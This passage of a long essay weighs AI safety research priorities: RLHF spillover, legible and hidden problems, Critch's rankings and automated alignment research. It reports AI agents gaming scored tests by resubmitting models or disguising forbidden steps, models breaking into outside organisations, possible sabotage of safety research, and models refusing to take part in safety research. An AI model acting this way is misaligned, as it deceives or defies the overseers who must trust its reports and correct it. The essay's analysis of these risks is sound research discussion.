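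He thought the spillover was small, because safety researchers were few, other techniques made models almost as useful, and commercial developers would have adopted RLHF anyway. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He also thought it unwise to delay AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want, because AI would then seem weaker than it was, and people would discover its real abilities later and react more abruptly. He compared this way of delaying AI to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes would stay painful and unpopular.

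A critic in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that RLHF was largely responsible for ChatGPT's success, and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated that it had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano thought RLHF contributed less to ChatGPT's success than its conversational format, its easy access and the progress since GPT-3 that people had overlooked.

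Christiano and the critic disagreed less after they compared assumptions. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of only 2% to 5%, which Christiano said he could probably accept. Christiano thought not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the extra money would go more directly into building such AI. Another reader thought total investment was much lower, which would make $10 billion a larger share.

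How much this matters depends on what people would do with the time. If an extra year would raise the chance of a safe outcome by five percentage points, each week is worth about 0.1 points. The delay is then worth 0.1 to 0.4 points on Christiano's estimate and 0.8 to 1.5 on the critic's. If RLHF caused the whole effect and its benefits raised the chance of a safe outcome by one point, it would clearly be worthwhile on Christiano's estimate but might do more harm than good on the critic's.

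The critic also cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which Microsoft had apparently trained without RLHF and which was much less dependable than ChatGPT. Others replied that Microsoft seemed to have trained it badly even by the standards of other methods. Sydney could also search the web, so users could plant material for it to find. The example is weak evidence because the claim about how Microsoft trained Sydney was a guess.

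A more general problem with Christiano's defence is that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the original work did less good as well as less harm. Suppose the benefits are worth one point and the spillover does two points of harm. If there was a 90% chance that somebody else would have done the same work at the same time, the original researchers are responsible for a gain of 0.1 points and a loss of 0.2, which is still a net loss. The critic also doubted that the work was so replaceable, recalling that people had earlier defended their work on RLHF by arguing that it might well not have happened without them. Christiano's defence could still hold if safety researchers studied RLHF years before it had much commercial value, and companies would have developed it by the time it did. The early work could then have provided knowledge without bringing the products forward much.

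The critic worried even more that ChatGPT had brought additional large companies into the race. Suppose spillover shifts the probabilities in the earlier example from 20/70/10 to 10/80/10, moving 10 points from a world with one clear leader to one with many close rivals. The costly method's value drops from 3.0 to 2.3 points, while the cheap method's hardly changes. Spillover can therefore make other people's safety research less useful. Another reader was more hopeful, expecting large companies to support regulation that would burden their smaller rivals, and the public to want regulation too because of the sudden progress.

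Researchers also disagree about the benefits of RLHF. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* notes that it tends to produce models that agree insincerely with users, and that it can reward deception that wins people's approval. Christiano accepts that progress on RLHF is not automatically progress on alignment. He favours research on problems that simple versions of RLHF do not solve, such as judging answers that people cannot check, or detecting when a model seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers.

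### Measuring spillover

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose testing for spillover by measuring how much a method improves both a safety goal and general abilities, such as recognising images or playing video games. More capable models often do better on safety tests, so a higher safety score alone does not show that a method improves safety more than ordinary progress would.

Suppose models usually gain one point on a safety test for every two points they gain in general ability. A method that adds four points of ability and two of safety only follows that trend. If it adds five points of safety instead, three of them are extra. The most cautious choice would be a method that adds safety without changing ability. Hendrycks and Mazeika show that this is roughly possible for anomaly detection, in which a model recognises inputs unlike those it was trained on.

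They expect that training models on users' preferences will also make the models more capable, because users prefer smarter models. Truthfulness has a similar problem, since a model can become more truthful just by knowing more. They recommend working on honesty (whether a model reports what it believes) and calibration (whether its confidence matches how often it is right).

Some researchers argue that they need more capable systems to study the most serious dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many important safety problems can be studied without such systems, and that the rest of the field will build them anyway.

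The test would detect methods that make a model better at mathematics or programming, but it could miss much of what the critic of RLHF feared. A method may barely change a model's test scores but make it pleasant and reliable enough for a hundred million people to use. The spillover then comes from revenue and investment. To measure it, researchers would also have to estimate how much more developers could earn from a model that uses the method.

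Competitive alignment involves a conflict, because the methods that developers adopt most readily also give them more money and reason to speed up. A method with no commercial value avoids this side effect, but developers may not use it unless a law or agreement requires them to. It makes more sense to weigh the side effect against a method's safety gain and adoption than to demand that the method have no side effect.

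### Problems that developers can and cannot see

Safety research can bring dangerous AI closer even if it makes no system more capable or profitable. Wei Dai (2025) argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that this happens when the research removes a developer's reason to wait. He calls a problem legible, such as AI helping people build biological weapons on request, if company leaders and policymakers understand it and so are unlikely to release a system until it is solved. A problem is illegible if they may overlook it because it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot.

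Suppose a company will release a powerful system as soon as researchers have solved every problem its leaders can see. The visible problems will take two years to solve and a hidden one will take three, so the company will release the system a year too early. If more researchers work on the visible problems and solve them in one year, the release will be two years too early. But if someone makes the leaders see the hidden problem, they will wait three years. Wei Dai therefore considers revealing a hidden problem almost as good as solving it.

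Hidden problems are hard to illustrate, because readers may dismiss any example as unimportant. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Wei Dai lists people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the danger that AI systems will be bad at philosophy when people rely on them for safety research or moral decisions. He nearly despairs of making everyone who matters understand all these problems, though he hopes future AI advisers might succeed. But as he points out, many of the problems are philosophical, so their success depends on the same philosophical ability he fears AI will lack.

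One reader of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* doubted that leaders would delay a release even for visible problems. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Wei Dai replied that his argument still applies to any problems that do stop a release.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of a visible fault. Other companies might release a system despite such a fault, so the calculation should include the chance that a developer will wait. Suppose fixing a visible fault raises the chance of a safe outcome by five percentage points if the developer would otherwise have released the system with the fault, but lowers it by three points if the developer would have waited, because the fix brings the release forward. The work then does more good than harm if the chance of waiting is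 below 62.5%.

Christiano's defence of RLHF suggests that researchers may have to solve visible problems in today's models before they can make progress on hidden ones in more capable systems, a possibility Wei Dai acknowledges. Another reader thought that many philosophical problems matter only for extremely capable AI, so people should leave them to aligned systems. Wei Dai's worry about philosophical ability applies here, because people would still have to judge whether those systems were good enough at philosophy.

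The distinction also depends on the audience, since a minister or chief executive may not see a problem that every alignment researcher knows. One reader suggested that many researchers already choose problems they think companies will overlook, and disagree with Wei Dai mainly about which problems those are.

Wei Dai's argument is most persuasive when a developer treats a short list of known faults as proof that everything else is safe, but it is a much weaker reason to leave those faults unsolved. Researchers could reduce the danger by publishing each solution with a list of the problems it does not address. Wei Dai similarly criticizes MIRI for concentrating on AI takeover caused by misalignment, because if somebody found a convincing way to align AI, the public might see no further reason to hold AI back, even though other dangers remained.

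### Questions to put to a proposal

Someone deciding whether to fund or join a project could start with these questions:

1. Which disaster would it prevent, and does success on the project's own terms solve the hard part of that problem?
2. How likely is it to succeed, and what result would show that it had failed?
3. In which possible worlds would it help, and how likely are they?
4. Who would have to use the result, and would they still pay for it in a close race?
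5. Would other researchers, companies or AI systems produce it in time anyway?
6. Would it make AI more capable, more profitable or available sooner?
7. Would it remove a developer's reason to wait while other dangers remain?

The most common error may be choosing a problem only because it is tractable. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano says many alignment projects do not address the key difficulties, partly because people are drawn to whatever they can make progress on. Researchers in other fields can choose problems just beyond their reach, but alignment was not chosen for being solvable. A project with a 5% chance of adding 5 points to the odds of a safe outcome has a higher expected value (0.25 points) than one with a 90% chance of adding 0.1 points (0.09 points).

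Neglect alone is not a good reason to choose a problem. One reader of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* suspected that people have good reason to ignore many of the problems listed as neglected. Researchers can also worry too much about side effects, such as making AI more capable. Another reader argued that this fear had done more to prevent useful alignment work than to slow AI down, though a third thought that dangerous progress was still the larger problem.

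Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against requiring every project to be directly linked to a particular disaster. Accidents in complex systems usually have many causes, such as commercial pressure, poor monitoring and a weak safety culture. Research that makes safety features cheaper can reduce the risk of several disasters without being designed to prevent any one of them. Its value still depends on whether developers add those features.

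## How the main research directions compare

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) gave each of ten existing areas of AI research a score out of ten for how much new contributions would help to prevent human extinction or an equally bad outcome. He also scored how much researchers would learn about the problem by working in each area and how neglected the area was, and he forecast how neglected it would be in 2030. He called all the scores entirely subjective.

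| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Training many AI agents together | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Mathematical theory of agents | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Limiting side effects | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
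| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Critch thought technical research would help mainly by preparing for governance demands, such as public pressure on companies to make AI fair or to keep it from causing extinction. A company can easily resist a demand that would take ten years of research to meet, but refusing is harder once researchers have published a method that works. He rated interpretability highly partly for this reason, and partly because institutions that rely on AI would cooperate more easily if they could understand one another's systems. Research on accountability might also lead people who object to unexplained AI decisions to object to unsupervised AI companies. Critch contrasted these companies with drug makers, which need permission to develop viruses and must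 let outsiders audit their precautions.

Computational social choice studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Critch rated it highly because he expected a world full of AI systems to change too quickly for people to monitor, and thought people would therefore need other algorithms to hold those systems to account.

He gave robustness and preference learning one point each because companies need them to sell products and will fund them anyway. Progress on them would mostly bring powerful systems to market sooner and leave less time for treaties. He gave training many agents together two points because he expected companies to use it to run fleets of fast, interacting machines. Teaching the machines to cooperate might prevent destructive conflicts, but might also help them operate without people.

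### Researchers who ranked the areas differently

Christiano replied that research on reliability might make products safer as well as letting them launch sooner. Suppose a new system scores 3 out of 10 for reliability and 3 for speed, gains a point in each every month, and launches when the two scores add up to 12. It launches after three months with a reliability of 6. Research that adds two points of reliability at the start lets it launch after two months with a reliability of 7. But if the company launches as soon as reliability reaches 6, whatever the speed, the same research brings the launch forward by two months and leaves reliability at 6.

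Critch confirmed that he had the second rule in mind, because he thinks reliability is the main factor in real deployment decisions. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits this rule, but Microsoft's release of the erratic Sydney chatbot suggests that companies do not all apply the same threshold. Robustness research therefore probably adds some safety and some acceleration.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued against the low scores using Critch's standard. If a government demands that AI systems almost never fool people into thinking they are human, developers need preference learning to train that behaviour and robustness to make sure it holds in unfamiliar situations. A commenter, Nisan, added that better alignment methods would strengthen demands that companies stop selling systems that do things nobody wants. Both objections are persuasive, because a regulator can hardly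 require aligned systems before anyone knows how to build them.

Daniel Filan objected that many governance demands are unjust or ineffective. Established companies can capture their regulator and get rules that are lenient on them and strict on newcomers. Critch agreed that researchers should serve legitimate demands, but valued Europe's data protection law for starting a process that governments could later improve.

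Kosoy thought the ranking depended on facts that nobody had established. She distinguished aligning one system with one user from aligning all AI systems, taken together, with society. To choose between these problems, researchers would have to know which problem people will solve anyway, which problem is harder, and whether solving the second depends on solving the first. They would also have to judge how bad life would be under a minority that controlled aligned AI. Critch answered with the story of the Production Web, which makes his worry concrete but does not show how likely that outcome is.

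Some of Critch's forecasts have held up since 2020. RLHF, a form of preference learning, became a standard part of building chatbots. The 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged messages around the Hugging Face attack resemble the fleets he feared. He wrote in 2020 that almost no public rules governed what a private laboratory built. Europe, California and New York have since passed some, though none works like a drug maker's licence.

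His score for robustness looks too low. Companies have a strong commercial incentive to keep their agents within their assignments, and they still haven't managed it. Hendrycks and a co-author later gave the highest importance rating to a related area, resistance to deliberate manipulation, because an AI system that monitors others must withstand attempts to fool it.

### What each direction needs in order to help

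The seven directions below differ most in who would have to adopt the results. Some need every developer of powerful AI to cooperate, while others can succeed even if developers keep racing.

| Direction | Where it helps most | Who must adopt it | Cost to them | Capability spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper alignment and oversight | Many close rivals | Every developer of powerful AI | Low, if the research succeeds | High, because it improves products |
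| Interpretability and auditing | Where developers have time or a duty to act on findings | Developers and regulators | Moderate | Moderate |
| Capability tests and demonstrations of risk | Before companies or states have agreed on limits | Developers and governments | Low | Low to moderate |
| Mathematical theory of agents | One clear leader, or a long pause | Whoever builds the strongest systems | Unknown, perhaps very high | Low at first, then hard to predict |
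| Cooperation among AI systems | Many actors with powerful AI | Most developers and users | Low to moderate | Moderate, because it improves teams of agents |
| Verification of agreements | An agreed slowdown | Rival states and chipmakers | High, mostly political | Low |
| Defences for society | Many actors and a gradual takeoff | Hospitals, utilities, software makers and governments | High, but widely shared | Low to moderate |

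**Alignment and oversight with fewer resources.** Once AI systems are more capable than people, people will have to supervise work they cannot fully check. Researchers study this problem now by having a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents that propose and test such methods, and report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026) that the agents outperformed human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents the work as a possible way for alignment to keep up with AI progress. This direction could help most in a close race, where developers reject methods that take too many resources.

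**Interpretability and auditing.** Earlier interpretability research found that a language model's refusals depend on a single direction in its internal activity. In 2026, AI agents used this finding in training methods that made a model harder to trick into giving harmful answers. This year's auditing results are less encouraging. After its models broke into outside organisations, Anthropic admitted in its assessment that its audits before release had not revealed such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a faulty hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. An audit helps only if somebody acts on it, so auditing is worth more where regulators can delay a release.

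**Capability tests and demonstrations of risk** do not make any system safer, but they can persuade companies and governments to accept limits. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to take part in safety research. The lack of confirmed sabotage is reassuring about those models, but newer ones have replaced them, and a system that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Demonstrations can also backfire by showing competitors what is possible.

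**Mathematical theory of agents.** Critch points out that people will repeat many operations with AI a million times or more. To be even 55% sure that none of a million operations causes a disaster, they need to be about 99.99994% sure that the average one is safe. Ordinary testing can hardly establish that level of confidence, but a proof might. Theory has advanced recently, for example with Collina and colleagues' theorem on competing misaligned advisers, but theorems often assume conditions that real systems do not meet.

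Theory is also less useful among close rivals if it leads only to methods that need far more computing power or time. Steve Byrnes made this point when asked what to work on if takeoff is slow and many actors have powerful AI. He thought companies might all accept an alignment tax of 1% more training time, but were unlikely to accept one of a hundred times as much computing power and three extra years of tests. A theory that offered only methods of the second kind would almost certainly be useless in a close race. It would probably be useless even with a fast takeoff and a single winner, because the careful developer would need an enormous lead to use them. Byrnes doubted, however, that such methods are the best theorists can hope for. For example, a theorem that showed which of two methods with a low alignment tax is safe would not add to that tax.

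He still considered alignment research a top priority, whether there is one leader or many, for three reasons. First, developers can pursue several routes to powerful AI, and research might show which is safest while people can still choose. Second, a slow takeoff does not guarantee a solution, since engineers can look at faulty software for years without knowing how to repair it. Third, companies, standards committees and governments may take years or decades to adopt a method after somebody has found it. The first reason is weaker now that developers have put hundreds of billions of dollars into language models, but the third is stronger because less time is left for adoption.

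**Cooperation among AI systems.** Anthropic reports in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that teams of AI agents found solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those of single agents. Testing each model alone may therefore miss dangers that appear when models work together, which supports Critch's concern about groups of systems. Christiano is less worried because he expects aligned systems to represent people in existing markets, firms and democracies, so he thinks new forms of cooperation would add less. Kosoy warns that if alignment is flawed, it might be better for AI systems to cooperate badly. The most useful research would help systems that serve different people keep agreements, while letting those people see what the systems arrange among themselves.

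**Research on verifying agreements** is nearly worthless if rivals do not want an agreement and may be essential if they do. *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that checks on data centres could soon be possible, but inspectors would also need to protect commercial and military secrets. Confidential computing, which hides data from a computer's operator while the computer processes it, might let an inspector check a training run without learning how it works. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* counts research towards wider use of confidential computing among the field's most important tasks.

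**Defences for society.** These defences do not depend on careless developers changing their behaviour. A hospital, for example, can repair its software without asking any AI company to slow down. The surge in disclosed vulnerabilities in June 2026 suggests that AI can speed up this work, at least where organisations install the repairs promptly.

Developers can also contain and monitor AI systems they do not trust, which limits the harm a misaligned system can do while researchers look for a more lasting solution.

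### The plan to automate alignment research

People who can do good alignment research are scarce, and AI systems can already write code and run experiments. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith (2025) wants researchers to aim first for AI that can safely do all the mental work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls this an alignment MVP (minimum viable product). Building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so this approach might work even if aligning a superintelligence is too hard for people to do unaided.

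The plan depends on people being able to tell good research from bad. Carlsmith distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. For example, a reader of a physics textbook can check its claims, or can ask who wrote it and how carefully. Researchers usually have good evidence that their human colleagues are trying to get things right. They have less evidence of this for an AI system, so they must rely more on checking its work.

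Carlsmith is most hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. He is less hopeful about conceptual research, where people often have no better way to check an argument than to think about it, and where experts disagree about which existing work is good. He would therefore automate the experimental work first. AI systems would do a huge amount of it, including research on detecting deception and judging difficult arguments, and people would use the results to automate the rest.

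AI systems doing alignment research might secretly seek power and sabotage the work or hold back their best ideas. They also have few examples of good alignment research to learn from. Companies might give these automated researchers too little time, computing power or attention, so Carlsmith still considers limits on AI progress extremely important.

The plan could fail even if no AI system sabotages anything. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated research might produce safety assessments that are convincing but disastrously wrong. Researchers cannot directly observe whether a system will do something terrible after release, so they have to infer it from behavioural tests, signals inside the model and experiments on weaker systems. Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements fuzzy tasks, because they have no clear standard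 of success and reasonable experts may disagree about them.

Combining several pieces of evidence is especially difficult. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system is misaligned, and a test passes every aligned system but also 10% of misaligned ones. Passing one such test lowers the chance of misalignment to about 2.4%. Passing three lowers it to 0.025% if the tests err independently, but leaves it at 2.4% if all three miss the same misaligned systems. A researcher who wrongly assumed independence would underestimate the danger about a hundredfold, even if every test result were correct. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to find such errors harder to spot in research done by AI than in research done by humans, partly because AI systems adapt their work more strongly to what people approve of.

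AI may also speed up alignment research less than it speeds up AI development. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, gives a possible reason: alignment may have fewer tasks that researchers can safely learn from by trial and error. For example, if AI did 90% of the work of building more capable systems at ten times the old speed, and people did the rest as before, progress would be 5.3 times as fast. If AI could do only half of alignment research at that speed, progress there would be 1.8 times as fast.

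### What the automated researchers achieved

The best evidence so far is about problems researchers can already measure. In an August 2026 experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to reduce ten known failures in small open models (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). The failures included deception, power seeking, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

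Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model on three to five tests whose questions the agents could not see. The agents read one another's results and tried again. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on test questions, and the program disqualified any method that clearly harmed the model's general abilities.

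Each test was scored by the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the new method closed. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven progress. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps on three tests gives an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%, and a method that leaves one test unimproved scores zero.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top-scoring methods also improved results on a test that Chen and colleagues had kept secret from the agents. Most of the gains persisted in simulated conversations of up to five turns designed to provoke bad behaviour, and in models up to 4.7 times as large.

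For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human ideas closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

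The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. People had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. If all 150 were equally good and each score had a random error of about three points, the top score would typically be about eight points too high. Luck of that size cannot explain the result on deception, but it makes narrower wins less impressive. Researchers at leading companies might also have produced stronger ideas with more time and better incentives.

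Monitors found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but some agents imitated the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden step. None of the cheating produced a winning method. An AI system that tried harder to avoid detection might do more damage.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on simulated audits, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The winning method used only about 2,400 training examples, while published methods for open models have used hundreds of thousands or more. This is a good sign for aligning models with few resources, but the audits covered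 only the ten failures, and nobody has tested whether the gains would last through extensive further training.

An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title is more accurate because the agents can work only on failures that somebody has already built good tests for.

### What this leaves for people

People still have to decide which failures matter and how to measure them. When the agents optimised for a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others, so people need to build several different tests for each failure and make them harder as models improve. Rare failures are especially hard to measure. If a system does something catastrophic once in a million tasks, researchers have to observe about three million tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Failures that appear only after days of work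 also take far longer to study than a half-hour training run allows.

People may also be needed for ideas in areas with little earlier research. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were variations on one approach, which built on published work. In one trial, removing the review of earlier research reduced the improvement by almost nine percentage points. But people may not remain more original than agents. When Chen and colleagues made agents discard unoriginal proposals, an AI judge rated the winning ideas as more novel than the human ones, though the agents' ideas did not always work better.

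Other decisions are political. In 2020, Critch called it a terrible idea to let future AI work out how society should make decisions, because people would then be less able to check its answers. Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable and persuade rivals to accept the same limit. Carlsmith thinks people can supervise automated research without slowing it much by letting it run and stepping in when they see a problem. If they stop supervising, they are relying on the AI being aligned, which the research was supposed to establish.

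Researchers who are good at improving scores on established tests now compete with a system that costs $4 an hour. The more valuable skill is now discovering overlooked failures and turning them into reliable tests, which makes that system more useful.

### What experts would prioritise

For its *Expert Survey* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research. It scored each area by multiplying its importance by its tractability, for a maximum of 25. Forecasting AI capabilities ranked first, and work in six of the top ten areas would improve tests for dangerous capabilities. Research on interactions among many AI systems and better oversight of AI agents also ranked high.

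The experts considered eight other areas very important but not tractable with $10 million over two years, so a government with far more money might choose differently. Multiplying importance by tractability also favours easier work, since an area rated 5 for importance and 2 for tractability scores 10, while one rated 3 and 4 scores 12. Each expert rated only part of the list, and if each had rated 20 areas, the average area would have received only about ten ratings. Neither rating directly measured whether rival developers would adopt the results, so the survey is a better guide to spending a modest grant than to making AI safe when developers compete.

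Irregular, an AI security company, similarly found that many of its most important priorities were also among the hardest. They tended to need governments, large partnerships or deep technical research. Its most cost-effective priorities were shared resources, test procedures and plans for responding to incidents.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a 2025 conference of AI scientists from different countries. It covers how to build trustworthy systems, assess their risks, and monitor and correct them after release. It is too broad to settle a choice between two projects. Its main value is political, because scientists whose governments compete can use a shared agenda to work together on problems such as testing and verification.

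### The dispute over how much is solved

Some researchers now think current alignment methods are nearly good enough. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. A month later, David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

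The optimists have two main reasons. First, language models now learn much of how to understand human values from human writing, whereas in 2019 leading researchers were debating whether AI could learn this at all. Second, AI has improved gradually, so developers have been able to find and correct failures. Garriga-Alonso expects this to continue because he thinks no new model will bring a decisive strategic advantage. New models need a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly. His confidence therefore depends on the question about leads that divides Christiano from Yudkowsky.

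Understanding human values does not guarantee acting on them. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because present models are not really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also think overseeing systems smarter than people is the decisive problem. Basic oversight methods have worked better than Greenblatt expected, but he thinks much of this will stop working with very superhuman models.

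Others think alignment is possible but doubt that companies will do enough. Greenblatt estimates that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says that companies must make AI "millions of times safer" to reach the standard people expect of nuclear reactors, and that they will not do so without regulation. Reducing a 5% risk a millionfold would leave one chance in 20 million, so even Dalrymple's lower estimate is far from that standard.

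The incidents of 2026 support part of each side's case. Companies survived serious failures and changed their training and tests, as Garriga-Alonso would expect. But Anthropic's audits had missed the problem, and companies can learn only from failures they survive. Current methods seem fairly good at correcting known faults in systems that people can still supervise, but there is little evidence that they will work on much more capable systems.

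If the optimists are right, there is less to gain from alignment methods that need fewer resources, and researchers should focus more on misuse, coups and the gradual loss of human influence. If Leike and Hubinger are right, neglecting alignment now would postpone the hardest part until researchers have the least time for it.

### Which directions suit which view

Interpretability and capability tests have the broadest support. A single leader needs them to decide whether to trust its own system, competing developers need them to find faults, and governments need them to know when to enforce a limit. Making aligned systems more competitive with unaligned ones is central to Christiano's plan, but it does much less to reduce the dangers that remain when every system obeys its owner. The ratings in the table follow from the arguments for each view, and individual supporters may rate the research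 differently.

| Direction | One actor must lead | Aligned systems in many hands | Agreements among institutions | Aligned systems can still do harm | Strong support from at least three views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper alignment and oversight | Some | Strong | Some | Little | No |
| Interpretability and auditing | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | **Yes** |
| Capability tests and demonstrations of risk | Strong | Strong | Strong | Some | **Yes** |
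| Mathematical theory of agents | Strong | Some | Some | Some | No |
| Cooperation among AI systems | Little | Some | Strong | Strong | No |
| Verification of agreements | Some | Some | Strong | Strong | No |
| Defences for society | Little | Strong | Strong | Some | No |
| Automated alignment research | Some | Strong | Some | Little | No |
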